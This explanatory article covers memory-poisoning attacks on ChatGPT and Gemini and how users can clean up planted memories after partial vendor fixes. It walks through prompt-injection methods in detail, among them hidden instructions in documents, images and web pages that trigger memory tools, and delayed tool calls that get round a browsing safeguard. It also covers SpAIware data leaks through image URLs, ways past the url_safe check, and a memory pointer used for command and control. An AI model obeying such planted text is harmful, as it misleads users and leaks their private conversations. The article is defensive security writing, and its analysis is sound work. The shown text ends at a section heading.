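# Cleaning up planted memories in ChatGPT and Gemini after the security fixes

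## How assistants store memories and how outsiders can write them

Long-term memory lets AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, carry information about a user from one chat to the next. The language model inside an assistant keeps nothing between chats on its own, because it produces each reply from the text it is given. The company that runs the assistant therefore adds a store outside the model. The assistant writes short notes about the user, called saved memories, into that store, and software includes them in the text the model receives in later chats.

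Outsiders can also use the memory store to influence the assistant. From 2024 on, security researchers showed that an outsider's text in a web page, document or image could make ChatGPT or Gemini save a note the user did not intend. Such a note is a planted memory. The researchers worked on their own accounts, and the vendors fixed some of the flaws they reported. A fix can stop new memories from being planted the same way but leave existing ones in the account, where they continue to shape answers. Whether this happens depends on where in the memory system the fix acts.

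### ChatGPT's memory at launch

OpenAI began testing memory on 13 February 2024 with a small portion of ChatGPT's free and paying users. According to its announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could tell ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. For example, if a parent mentioned that their toddler loved jellyfish and later asked for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT would suggest a jellyfish in a party hat. A settings page listed the memories and let users delete single entries, clear the whole list or turn the feature off.

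Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a 2024 post on the blog of the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how ChatGPT stores memories. Rehberger got ChatGPT to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI places ahead of every conversation, and found a new tool in it named "bio". A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model writes a request in a set format. Whatever the model passed to bio became a memory entry. A plain request to remember a liking for cookies was enough to create one, and the notice "Memory updated" appeared above the reply. Rehberger found the entries at the end of the system prompt, as a list of sentences that OpenAI's software pasted into each new chat.

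Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put this kind of system into two equations. Let M be the stored memories and U the user's input, which includes both the question and any page or file that comes with it. Then

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

W, the memory writer, produces new entries. In a later chat with input U′, R picks the memories to show the model G, which generates the reply y. For ChatGPT, W is the model's own tool call and R returns the whole list. In the first equation, the attached page is part of U, so text that the user never wrote reaches the memory writer. Writing also only adds to M, so if a vendor improves W, everything already in M stays as it was.

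The most important rule for cleanup is that deleting a chat does not delete the memories ChatGPT made from it. The user has to delete the memory itself. OpenAI stated this rule at launch, and its help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, still gave it in October 2026. If someone becomes suspicious of a web page and deletes the chat in which ChatGPT read it, the memory entry remains, but the best evidence of where it came from is lost. The 2024 memory list offered little help in tracing an entry. OpenAI described memories as not linked to specific conversations, and Rehberger noticed that the date beside each entry was not the date on which ChatGPT had saved it.

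### Instructions hidden in what the assistant reads

Attackers plant memories through indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for instructions that an attacker places in content an assistant is likely to read, rather than entering them in the chat. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a mild example. A user asks an assistant to research apartments that meet certain criteria, but someone has added text to one listing so that an AI reading it will pick that apartment whatever the user prefers. If the attack works, the user gets a worse recommendation and may never learn why.

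In the apartment case, the damage can end with the chat. If the assistant can also save memories, the damage can continue into later chats, because the hidden text can be written to trigger the save tool. A year before OpenAI's test began, Greshake and colleagues had already listed copying an injection into memory as a way to make it persist across sessions.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases to explain why the models follow planted instructions. Attackers used to smuggle commands into databases by typing them into web forms. Programmers stopped this with parameterised queries, which keep the typed values separate from the command so that the database never runs them. Language models have no equivalent, because they receive the standing instructions,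 the user's request and the web page as one run of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predict what comes next.

Developers label parts of a model's input with tags that mark where the text came from, such as the user or a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these tags matter inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then put an entire conversation inside user tags, including lines written in the style of the model's own reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the classifier scored the reasoning-style lines as 85% reasoning and 2% user text, despite their user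 tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier measured the least confusion about roles and 70% when it measured the most.

Planted memories can be hard to detect because a saved memory is typically a sentence about what the user likes or does, and anyone can write one. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that developers often tell an agent to save whatever is relevant or important, so a false fact that fits this policy can be saved without any command for a filter to catch. They also found that agent systems typically store what the model decides to save without checking it, and keep no robust record of its provenance, meaning which chat, file or page it came from.

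Models have become better at resisting injected instructions. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced training data that teaches models to prioritize the most trusted source of instructions, and OpenAI later trained GPT-5.6 on injections from GPT-Red, a model it had built to automate attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks made directly through chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in content that agents process. The higher figure is the relevant one for planted memories, although OpenAI was not measuring memory writes specifically.

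In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often slightly older models saved planted memories. They paired 500 documents with false memories about a user, such as preferences and beliefs, and used an automated search to find wording that worked. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. A cruder attack, a fake user review, succeeded in 4.2% and 0% of cases respectively, so the attacker's effort makes a very large difference. On the real ChatGPT website, 24 of 25 attempts succeeded, but the team had picked those 25 from attacks that had already worked in the laboratory.

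### Four places to intervene

Researchers usually sort memory defences by when they act. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, distinguishes defences that act before storage, on retrieval and just before the agent uses a memory. For cleaning up an account, four points matter:

- the write step, at which the assistant decides to save something
- the stored entry, as it sits in the account between chats
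- the read step, at which software puts stored memories before the model in a new chat
- the outward channel, meaning any route by which the assistant can send data to an outside server

In an invented case, close to one that Pulipaka and colleagues use, a user asks an assistant in March to summarise a page of headphone reviews. The page's owner has hidden text in it that makes the assistant save the memory "the user prefers Brand X". In June the same user asks the assistant which headphones to buy.

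A defence at the write step could have blocked our user's false memory in March. Rehberger recommended that assistants stop calling tools automatically once outside text has entered a chat, or at least let the user decide first. Our user would presumably have said no if asked whether to save a preference for Brand X. Vendors can also instruct the model not to save anything just because a document says to, but results are uneven. When Pulipaka and colleagues added a simple instruction like this, GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8% of the false memories. An automatically optimised version reduced that to zero. The same optimised defence limited Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, to 6.2%, but the rate rose again, to 64.6%, once the researchers let the attack adapt to it. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of memory attacks, likewise found that write-time defences handle direct planting fairly well but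 fail much more often against subtler forms.

But if the vendor installs a perfect filter in April, the filter will check only what comes in from then on. The Brand X entry came in during March, so the filter won't affect it.

The vendor could run its filter over old entries and delete what looks bad. This is harder than filtering at the write step because the page is no longer available and only a five-word sentence is left. A planted sentence saying that the user prefers Brand X looks plausible, since plenty of people do. Bhowmik provides some evidence of how badly a model judges memories out of context. In that study, a small Google model rated retrieved memories one at a time as trustworthy or not, without the conversation they came from. None of the memories were planted, but the model still rejected 2.2% of those it judged, which withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions.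 A blind audit of 50 sampled rejections found grounds in the content for only 2. I would not be comfortable letting such a model delete memories.

Once the user finds the Brand X line in settings and deletes it, no later chat will contain it. But the page of reviews still contains the hidden text, which could plant the memory again if the user has the assistant reread the page in July.

Blocking a memory at the read step leaves the entry in the account but keeps the model from seeing it. The simplest way is to turn memory off. At launch, ChatGPT neither created nor used memories while the feature was off. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, turning saved memory off doesn't delete existing memories, so a user who turns it back on should expect Brand X to return with everything else. A filter such as Bhowmik's also acts at this step, and its mistakes do less harm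 than a deletion tool's would because wrongly withheld memories remain in storage. Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy in the answers.

With no fix at the read step, ChatGPT's 2024 design put the Brand X line into every chat, even one about tax returns, though it would rarely have affected the answers there. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave various models false memories about preferences and beliefs, the memories affected 42% to 85% of conversations on related topics and at most 6% of unrelated ones. The user may therefore see no sign of the entry until headphones come up, and even then a recommendation for Brand X is unlikely to alarm them.

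Another kind of planted memory makes the assistant send data to an attacker. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that this can happen without any visible message, because opening a link or loading an image sends the full web address to the server, and the address can contain private information. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes one countermeasure, which tries to detect when an address would contain something the assistant learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either asks the user to confirm the transmission or blocks it.

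Closing the channel makes an old memory entry harmless if its only purpose is to send data out, as long as the attacker has no other route. The Brand X entry is unaffected because it doesn't send data. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its help text for Lockdown Mode, a setting that restricts outbound requests. It warns that an injection could still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response (quoted in Willison, 2026).

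| Where the repair acts | Future planting | Entries already stored |
|---|---|---|
| Write step | Prevented or made harder | Unchanged and still active |
| Stored entry (deletion) | Still possible | Removed, if someone finds them |
| Read step | Still possible, unless the repair also blocks writing | Kept, but harmless while the model does not see them |
| Outward channel | Still possible | Kept; they cannot send data by the closed route, but can still bias answers |

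Deletion can be incomplete in systems that build new memories from old ones. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) warns that removing only the visible entry can leave its content in summaries, search indexes and other copies. The survey cites an experiment with an agent that learned new skills from its earlier ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and also removing the skills built from them recovered more, but not all of it. ChatGPT's 2024 memory list was easier to clean than the memory summary OpenAI introduced later, because the list contained separate sentences that a user could read and delete one at a time.

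## May to July 2024: false memories in ChatGPT, removed by hand

OpenAI opened ChatGPT's memory to all Plus subscribers outside Europe and Korea on 29 April 2024. Thurrott (2024) reported that, in response to feedback from the February test, the release included a new notice telling users when ChatGPT had updated their memories. Within weeks, Johann Rehberger showed that outsiders could cause those updates. He tried getting outside text into a chat through a cloud document, an uploaded image and a web page.

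### Three routes into memory

Planting memories through a cloud document worked straight away. ChatGPT had just gained Connected Apps, which let it open files in a user's Google Drive or Microsoft OneDrive, and Rehberger tested the feature the day after he noticed it. He put instructions in a Google Doc and referred to the document in a chat. According to his May post on Embrace The Red, ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a separate memory and used the memories in a new chat. For a video, he hid the instructions inside a longer document, which is closer to what a victim would open.

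Rehberger got the image attack working first. When he asked ChatGPT to analyse a picture containing instructions, it saved memories from the picture too. He gave no success rate for documents or images, but found no sign of a defence against either attack.

When browsing, ChatGPT fetched Rehberger's test page but did not call bio, the tool that writes memories. He first suspected a real security control, such as software that disables tools once a web page is in the chat, but further testing ruled this out. The call was probably blocked by the model itself or by a second model that checked for instructions. Rehberger got around this with a page that requested a picture and a memory together, which worked at least two or three times. He also used delayed tool invocation, in which hidden text makes the tool call depend on a later message from the user. This worked a few times but was unreliable.

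This partial defence did not last long. In a follow-up post on Embrace The Red, *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, Rehberger reported that after only minor changes to his wording, web pages added and deleted memories close to 100% of the time. One page was less dependable when the account already held memories, so he wrote another for that case. Because he had tuned these pages himself, the figure measures how well a prepared attack worked, not how often ordinary users encountered one.

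Rehberger could make ChatGPT save dozens of false memories at once. He could also make it delete every memory in the account with one simple injection. ChatGPT sometimes called its tools at random, so an odd entry did not prove that somebody had planted it.

### One entry that disabled ChatGPT

In July, Rehberger made ChatGPT unusable with one planted memory. He worded it as a user preference for having every question answered with a notice that ChatGPT was under maintenance. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* describes how ChatGPT then gave that notice in reply to everything, in new chats as well as the old one. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) later classed the attack as a loss of availability, one of the three properties that security specialists traditionally protect, along with confidentiality and integrity.

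Some users would presumably believe the notice and wait, and others would start a new chat, which helps with many ChatGPT problems but not this one. The interview study *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found that a substantial group of participants thought memory lasted only within one conversation. The paper links this belief to a habit of opening new chats to "reset" an assistant stuck on a flawed instruction.

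Rehberger's recovery method was to open the memory list, find the suspicious entry and delete it. In 2024 the list was in ChatGPT's settings, under Personalization. Users could instead switch memory off, which would stop the false notices but leave the entry in the account and stop ChatGPT from using their genuine memories.

At launch, OpenAI also let users remove a memory by telling ChatGPT to forget it. That is a poor option when ChatGPT answers everything with a maintenance notice, but the settings page works whatever the model replies. To find the cause quickly, users could have opened a temporary chat, which used no memories. If ChatGPT answered normally there, the fault was probably in memory.

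### A false fact is harder to find

The maintenance entry was easy to clean up because the user could tell that something was wrong and could find a sentence about maintenance in the list. A false fact, such as the Brand X preference in the headphone example, causes no visible fault. The user's best chance of catching it was the "Memory updated" notice, which Rehberger called the primary indicator that something unwanted might have happened. Clicking on the notice showed what ChatGPT had saved or deleted, but by then the change was already in the account.

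Later studies of real accounts suggest that the notice was too routine to work well as a warning. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory updates in the chat histories of 80 ChatGPT users. Only 4% followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. In the conversations that produced memories, an update came about once every eleven prompts. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined the histories of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that over 95% of entries came without a request. Both teams identified requests by searching the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", so they would have counted any planted memory as an ordinary unrequested one.

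Users who did open the list could also mistake genuine entries for false ones. Dash, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge how well each user's history supported each memory. It rated 5% of the memories as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of these had innocent explanations. ChatGPT had taken some details from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see, and when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, it had recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Because the list did not link entries to the original chats, users could not tell from it whether an unfamiliar entry came from an attack, an overreading of something they had said, or a file they had forgotten uploading.

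When there are dozens of false entries, deleting them individually is slow, and the user may miss one. Clearing the whole list is quick, but it also deletes the user's own memories, leaving the user no better off than if an attacker had wiped the list.

### Replacing memories that an attacker deletes

Once a user has found a planted memory, removing it takes a few clicks. Replacing a deleted memory requires a copy, which the user may not have. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. In *Request to Restore Lost Memories*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, Barış describes asking for lost memories back within minutes of losing them. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not restore deleted memories and that the logs were not accessible for that purpose.

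OpenAI has recovered some memories after a fault in its own systems. IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025) records that ChatGPT memories went missing on 6 November 2025. OpenAI's status updates, apparently about the same incident, report a partial recovery for some affected users and possible gaps for people who had created new memories in the meantime. OpenAI may only have reconnected entries that still existed, which is easier than reversing a deletion.

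Users can make their own backup. TechRadar's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* recommends copying the contents of the memory panel into a text document. ChatGPT cannot import that text, so the user has to ask it to remember each item again, one message at a time. This could take a while, since participants who had any memories in the study by Dash, Wu and colleagues averaged about 32 updates. A copy made after an attack will also contain the planted entries, and the user has to leave those out when restoring the rest. OpenAI later added version history for saved memories on some plans.

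### Rehberger's proposals

Besides his main proposal, to block or confirm tool calls in chats containing outside text, Rehberger wanted ChatGPT to ask for confirmation every time before deleting all memories. This would give the user a chance to save the list first. He also wanted OpenAI to limit how many memories ChatGPT could save at once. A limit would not make an injection less likely to work, but it would leave the user with a few false entries to find instead of dozens.

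In the follow-up on browsing, Rehberger suggested taint tracking, in which software labels outside text as untrusted and tracks where it goes, so it can withhold sensitive tools from any chat the text has reached. He conceded that the model might still call a tool at random. Rehberger proposed the labels for chats, but they would be just as useful on stored memories. If OpenAI had saved the label with each memory, a user could have checked only the memories ChatGPT saved in chats that contained outside text.

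Rehberger had two more ideas specifically for web pages. ChatGPT could read condensed text from Bing's index instead of connecting to the site, which would give an attacker less control over what the model reads. A second model could check whether the returned text still served the user's original aim. Rehberger suspected OpenAI had already begun doing this check.

OpenAI already let developers of custom versions of ChatGPT mark an action as consequential, which made ChatGPT check with the user before performing it. Rehberger notes that OpenAI decided not to require approval for saving memories. It may have wanted to spare users the inconvenience, since few people would want to approve a memory at every eleventh prompt, though Rehberger's main proposal would have interrupted them less often because it applied only to chats containing outside text.

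### "Model safety issue"

In May 2024 Rehberger reported to OpenAI that outside text could trigger the memory tool. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected on Embrace The Red that the attack damaged the integrity of the memories in a user's profile and affected every later conversation. In his view, letting untrusted data add or delete memories was a security vulnerability and had nothing to do with model safety. He presented the maintenance demonstration as further evidence.

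Rehberger also wrote that he would like to understand OpenAI's reasoning. The best guide to it is the rules of the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, when the programme launched in April 2023, its rules excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses, unless the problems had a further security impact that OpenAI could directly verify. OpenAI explained that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research.

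There is a good case for applying this to planted memories. ChatGPT used a tool it was allowed to use, because the model had followed the wrong instructions. Rehberger did not break into an account or get past a permission check. He himself accepts that prompt injection has no fix that is certain to work every time. His browsing tests also support OpenAI's position, since the company's mitigation worked only until he changed his wording. Users could also see and delete their memories.

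But the memory tool, unlike the model that calls it, is ordinary software. OpenAI could not guarantee that the model would ignore a malicious page, but it could have made a discrete change to the software so that it asked the user before saving anything from a chat that contained a web page. Rehberger has the stronger case on this point. The attack also altered stored data in a user's account, which is arguably the kind of further security impact that OpenAI's rules allowed for.

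Google's bounty rules from October 2023 (Google, 2023) cover prompt injections that are invisible to the victim and change the state of the victim's account, but not false content that people produce in their own sessions. This is close to the distinction Rehberger wanted OpenAI to make. A planted ChatGPT memory fits the first category fairly well, although the "Memory updated" notice made the change not completely invisible.

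OpenAI's label affected the chance of a fix. The bounty rules sent model safety issues to a separate form, where OpenAI's researchers could use them to improve the model, and offered no reward for them. With the ticket closed, Rehberger had no patch to wait for and users had no version number to check. OpenAI might still make the model more resistant, as it seems to have done for browsing, without telling anyone. The timeline in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* shows that OpenAI released a security fix only after Rehberger demonstrated in June that a planted memory could continuously leak a user's chats. Even after that fix, memories could still be planted.

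Memories already in an account stayed until the user removed them. Neither Rehberger nor OpenAI reported any search of users' accounts for planted entries.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second bounty for safety problems that don't meet its definition of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). It covers outside text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or take a harmful action, provided that the attack works at least half the time. Rehberger's later web pages would have met that threshold, though his first attempts at browsing might not have. OpenAI does not mention memory in the announcement, so its reviewers would have to decide whether saving a false preference counts as a harmful action.

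## September 2024: OpenAI stops the data leak but not the planting

In June 2024, a month after his first report on planted memories, Rehberger sent OpenAI a second one. This time the memory made ChatGPT send everything the user typed, and everything it replied, to a server Rehberger controlled. The attack, which he named SpAIware, combined the memory tool with an older flaw in how ChatGPT displayed images. In September, OpenAI fixed only the image flaw.

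### The image leak

ChatGPT formats its replies in Markdown, a notation that can insert an image from a web address. The app fetches the image without a click from the user. Hidden instructions in a chat can make ChatGPT insert an image address on the attacker's server with some of the user's words added at the end. The attacker then reads those words in the server's log.

Rehberger reported this leak to OpenAI in April 2023. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he recalls emailing the report and finding little interest in a fix. He also told Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same flaw, and in May 2023 Microsoft set a browser rule that generally stopped images from loading. OpenAI released its first fix in December, a day after Rehberger captured a conversation in a live demonstration with the victim's consent.

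OpenAI's fix was a check named url_safe. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, the ChatGPT website sent each image's address to OpenAI's servers before loading the image. If the servers returned "false", the website did not load the image, so the attacker's server received no request. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, found this "a bit weird", since OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside domains.

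OpenAI did not disclose how the check decided which addresses to allow. Rehberger tried a separate address for each of the 36 letters and digits, and nine of them passed. He then leaked the word "hi" by having ChatGPT load one image per letter. This showed that the check had not completely stopped the leak, although stealing a whole conversation this way would take many requests and the user would be more likely to notice.

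Rehberger also thought the check ran in the wrong place. The software on the user's device had to call url_safe and act on the answer, so OpenAI had to build the check into every app separately, and the iPhone app did not have it. He suggested running the check on OpenAI's servers, where one change would protect every app. He guessed that OpenAI had not done this because it wanted replies to appear on screen as the model wrote them. The following year, OpenAI shipped its macOS and Android apps without the check, which confirmed his concern.

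### From one chat to every chat

Before ChatGPT had memory, the image leak lasted only as long as the chat. If a user asked ChatGPT to summarise a hostile page, the attacker could collect what the user wrote in that conversation. A new chat did not include the page's instruction to leak data.

SpAIware removed this limit. In Rehberger's June demonstration, the user opened a web page through ChatGPT on a Mac, and hidden text on the page made ChatGPT save a memory containing an instruction to add the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the address of an image. OpenAI's software put every saved memory, including this instruction, into every new chat. The image was visible on screen in Rehberger's first video, but he made it invisible in a later one.

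The wording on his page stopped working sometime in July. OpenAI may have made the model more resistant, as it seems to have done for browsing that spring. If so, he soon got around the change with new wording.

A later chat could leak only if the planted entry was still in the account, memory was on, the model followed the entry, and the app loaded the image. The user could delete the entry or turn memory off, and OpenAI's September fix stopped the app from loading the image.

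### What the update did to an affected account

OpenAI put the check into version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app, and Rehberger disclosed the attack at the BSides Vancouver Island conference on 20 September. The version number appears to include the year and the day of the year, which would make the date 3 September 2024. If so, Mac users could use the number to tell roughly how old their copy was.

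Suppose a web page planted the SpAIware memory in someone's account in August, and the user updated the Mac app in September. Rehberger published no test of such an account before and after the update, so the rest of this example is inferred from how the parts work.

The entry would have stayed, because OpenAI keeps saved memories in the user's account until the user deletes them, and installing a new app does not remove them. The model would still have received the entry in each new chat, and might still have followed it by writing an image address that contained the user's latest message. But the updated app would have checked the address with url_safe before loading the image. If the result was negative, the app would not have loaded the image, and the attacker would have received nothing.

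For people who already had the planted memory, this fix was in one way better than a filter on new memories, because it made the August entry far less dangerous without anyone having to find it. Any false facts from the same page, such as the Brand X preference in the headphone example, would have kept their effect.

The check could also have helped OpenAI find affected accounts. Each time the model followed the planted memory, the updated app would have sent the attacker's address to OpenAI for checking. An account would have stood out if chat after chat produced rejected addresses on the same unfamiliar server. Rehberger had pointed out in December 2023 that a central check should let OpenAI monitor for attacks and notice patterns. Records of rejected addresses would be better evidence than the memory list, because they show actual attempts to send data. Neither Rehberger nor OpenAI has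 reported that the company used such records to look for planted memories.

### A second device

Whether an affected user was safe also depended on which apps the user had. Rehberger's posts allow the following reconstruction:

| ChatGPT app | When it gained the image check |
|---|---|
| Website | December 2023 |
| iPhone | September 2024 |
| macOS | September 2024, in version 1.2024.247 |
| Android | No date published; released without the check |

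A user might have updated the app on a Mac at home but not on a Mac at work. The planted memory was in the account, so it would have reached both, but only the updated app would have blocked the image. Chats on the work computer would presumably have continued to leak. Some users were probably in this position for a while, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT macOS app release notes* from that autumn told people to check for updates and restart the app.

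An old app might also have leaked chats from an updated one. When the updated app refused to load an image, the image's address probably remained in the text of ChatGPT's reply. Opening that conversation later in the old app would probably have loaded the image and sent the data. Rehberger did not test this either.

Each update protected only the device it was installed on. Deleting the planted memory stopped it from affecting new chats on every device, so a user who found it had good reason to delete it before updating. Users also had reason to copy the memory's text before deleting it, because it contained the address of the server that had been receiving their data, and neither deleting nor updating could retrieve data already sent.

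### Why "patched" was misleading

Rehberger wrote on Embrace The Red that, after the fix, outside text "can still invoke the memory tool" and have ChatGPT save anything. He advised users to "regularly review the memories the system stores about them" and to clean up anything suspicious or incorrect.

Some press accounts gave the impression that OpenAI had fixed the whole problem. The Hacker News first called the vulnerability "now-patched" and explained only further down that OpenAI had closed the route by which data left. SC Media, summarising that story, wrote that the vulnerability "has since been addressed". The headline of BGR's *ChatGPT memory exploit left your private chat data exposed* (2024) continued "but OpenAI fixed it", although the article called the fix partial and told readers to review their memories.

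Someone who used ChatGPT only in a browser could still pick up a planted memory. BGR also wrote that ChatGPT's memory could not be affected through the website, but this confuses the leak with the planting. The website's image check would have stopped the SpAIware image from loading, but it did not affect the memory tool. If a browser user later signed in on a Mac with an old version of the app, the planted memory could start sending data.

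TechSpot and TechRadar's *Hacker creates false memories in ChatGPT to steal victim data* were more accurate. Both called the fix partial and said outside text could still get into ChatGPT's memory. TechSpot was unsure whether other versions of the app had the flaw, but Rehberger had already found it on iPhone and Android.

Readers who believed that OpenAI had patched the whole flaw would update the app and see no reason to open their memory list, so any planted memory would stay there.

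In March 2026, OpenAI described attacks on agents in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a way to influence the system, such as a web page. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. In SpAIware, loading an image was one sink, and saving a memory was arguably another. OpenAI's September 2024 fix closed the first but left the second open. This was a sensible priority, because a stolen conversation usually does more harm than a bad headphone recommendation, and software can check a web address more reliably than it can judge whether a user really likes a particular brand.

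### What OpenAI told users

OpenAI did not announce the fix in its release notes. The notes for the macOS app skip from 6 August 2024 to 30 October, and neither entry mentions the image leak or planted memories. The August entry lists enhanced security for local data storage, but this concerns files on the user's computer. The general *ChatGPT release notes* have no entry between 8 August and 19 November.

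The gap in the general notes is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to keep quiet about the flaw, because the notes also omit the company's 5 September announcement that memory was now available to Free, Team and Enterprise users as well as Plus subscribers. OpenAI could also have written to affected users privately, although neither the company nor Rehberger has reported that it did.

In September 2024, OpenAI stopped planted memories from sending data out through images. The same month, it extended memory to many more people, though outsiders could still plant false facts in it. It also made memories easier to review by letting users hover over the "Memory updated" notice and click "Manage memories" to see the whole list. OpenAI presented this as a way to remove unwanted memories but didn't warn that a web page might have written some of them.

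Users could not rely on the public catalogue of software flaws either. Schwartzman (2024) described a related leak that June in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*. One injection tells ChatGPT to remember a personal detail, and another sends it out weeks later. He reported the leak through OpenAI's bounty programme and was told that his report was not applicable. MITRE, an organisation that issues the catalogue's identifiers, told him it could not issue one because ChatGPT was a web application that customers did not control.

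### Memories that fetch new instructions

Within weeks of the September fix, Rehberger had a more powerful version of the attack. He reported it to OpenAI in early October 2024 and later presented it at Black Hat Europe, a security conference. The memory planted by SpAIware contained the attacker's full instruction, while the memory planted by the new version told ChatGPT to open a web page and follow the instructions there.

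Security specialists call such an arrangement command and control. The attacker runs a central server, and compromised machines check it for orders. In Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, Rehberger describes how he built such a system from ordinary text. ChatGPT first picked up the memory from a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. He had planned for ChatGPT to check for new instructions once a day, but in the demonstration it checked whenever the user started a new conversation or said hello. Because ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had already read, the memory included a counter that sent ChatGPT to a fresh page each time.

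The first instruction that ChatGPT fetched changed the user's name in memory. Others added more false memories, until the stored entries described the user as a 102-year-old called Neo who lived in the Matrix. Rehberger then had ChatGPT draw a picture of the user based on those memories. He could have sent different instructions the next day without touching the account again.

The image check did not prevent this, because url_safe accepted GitHub's addresses. Rehberger could not use GitHub to collect stolen data, since only its owner, Microsoft, could read the server logs. He instead found a cloud storage service that also passed the check and let customers see incoming requests. The September fix had therefore blocked the original SpAIware image but left at least one other way to send data out.

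*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a paper that analyses prompt injections as malware, classifies the demonstration as spyware. It calls the memory's persistence "retrieval-independent", meaning that ChatGPT loaded the entry in every chat, whatever the subject.

The order of steps matters when cleaning up such an account. The user should delete the pointer to the outside page first, because while it remains, ChatGPT can fetch instructions to write the false name and age again. The user should delete it in settings rather than open a new chat to ask ChatGPT what it remembers, because in the demonstration a new chat made ChatGPT check for instructions. The user then still has to find the memories the pointer created, and nothing in the 2024 list connected them to it.

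### Judging a pointer

A stored pointer is harder to judge than a stored fact. A user who reads "the user is 102 years old" knows at once whether it is true, and its meaning won't change. The meaning of a pointer depends on a page that somebody else can edit. The page might look harmless when the user checks it and contain a hostile instruction a week later. Or the owner might have already removed a hostile instruction, in which case the user can't find out what ChatGPT did.

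A filter that checks stored memories has the same difficulty. It can check a false preference, even if badly, from the sentence alone, but for a memory that points to a web page, it would also have to check the page, and do so again before every use in case the page had changed. The address may not help much, since Rehberger used one of the best-known sites on the web.

Pointers are easier to notice, however. Most saved memories describe the user, and few ordinary ones contain an instruction to open a web page at the start of each conversation. A user could reasonably delete any such entry without working out what the page was for. This would occasionally remove something useful, such as a request to consult the user's own project page, but the user could easily save that again. The Brand X preference is harder to notice because it looks like the other entries, even though its meaning is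 clear.

OpenAI strengthened url_safe around August 2025, and Rehberger reports that this stopped the attacks he had shown at Black Hat. The check now lets ChatGPT load an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. This makes data much harder to extract, because the crawler will not have found an address made up to contain someone's private message. But the address of a public page need not contain private data, and the rule as OpenAI describes it would let ChatGPT open a page the crawler has seen. OpenAI cautions that the check does not guarantee that a page is free of harmful instructions.

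## December 2024 to 2026: planted memories in Gemini and Google's response

In the autumn of 2024, soon after OpenAI's image fix, Rehberger paid for a month of Gemini Advanced, the paid version of Gemini, to test its new memory feature. An existing safeguard made planting memories harder, because Gemini generally would not use certain sensitive tools, apparently including the one that saved memories, while reading outside content. Rehberger got around this by making Gemini wait for the user's next reply.

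### Saved info in late 2024

Google called the feature Saved info. According to the 14 December 2024 version of Google's help page *Save info & preferences in Gemini Apps*, it worked only in English and only for Gemini Advanced subscribers with personal accounts. They could type an entry into a form or ask Gemini to remember something during a chat. A settings page listed the entries, with options to edit or delete each one, and a switch turned the feature off.

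Gemini would not save anything Google's systems flagged as a possible breach of its terms of service. This might have kept out an abusive entry, but a false preference for Brand X headphones breaks no rules. The label "Your saved info" was more useful for noticing such an entry. It usually appeared among the sources under answers that used a saved entry, though Google warned that it sometimes appeared by mistake. If users saw it under a headphone recommendation but had never told Gemini anything about headphones, they had a reason to check their list of saved entries.

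### How an ordinary reply saved false memories

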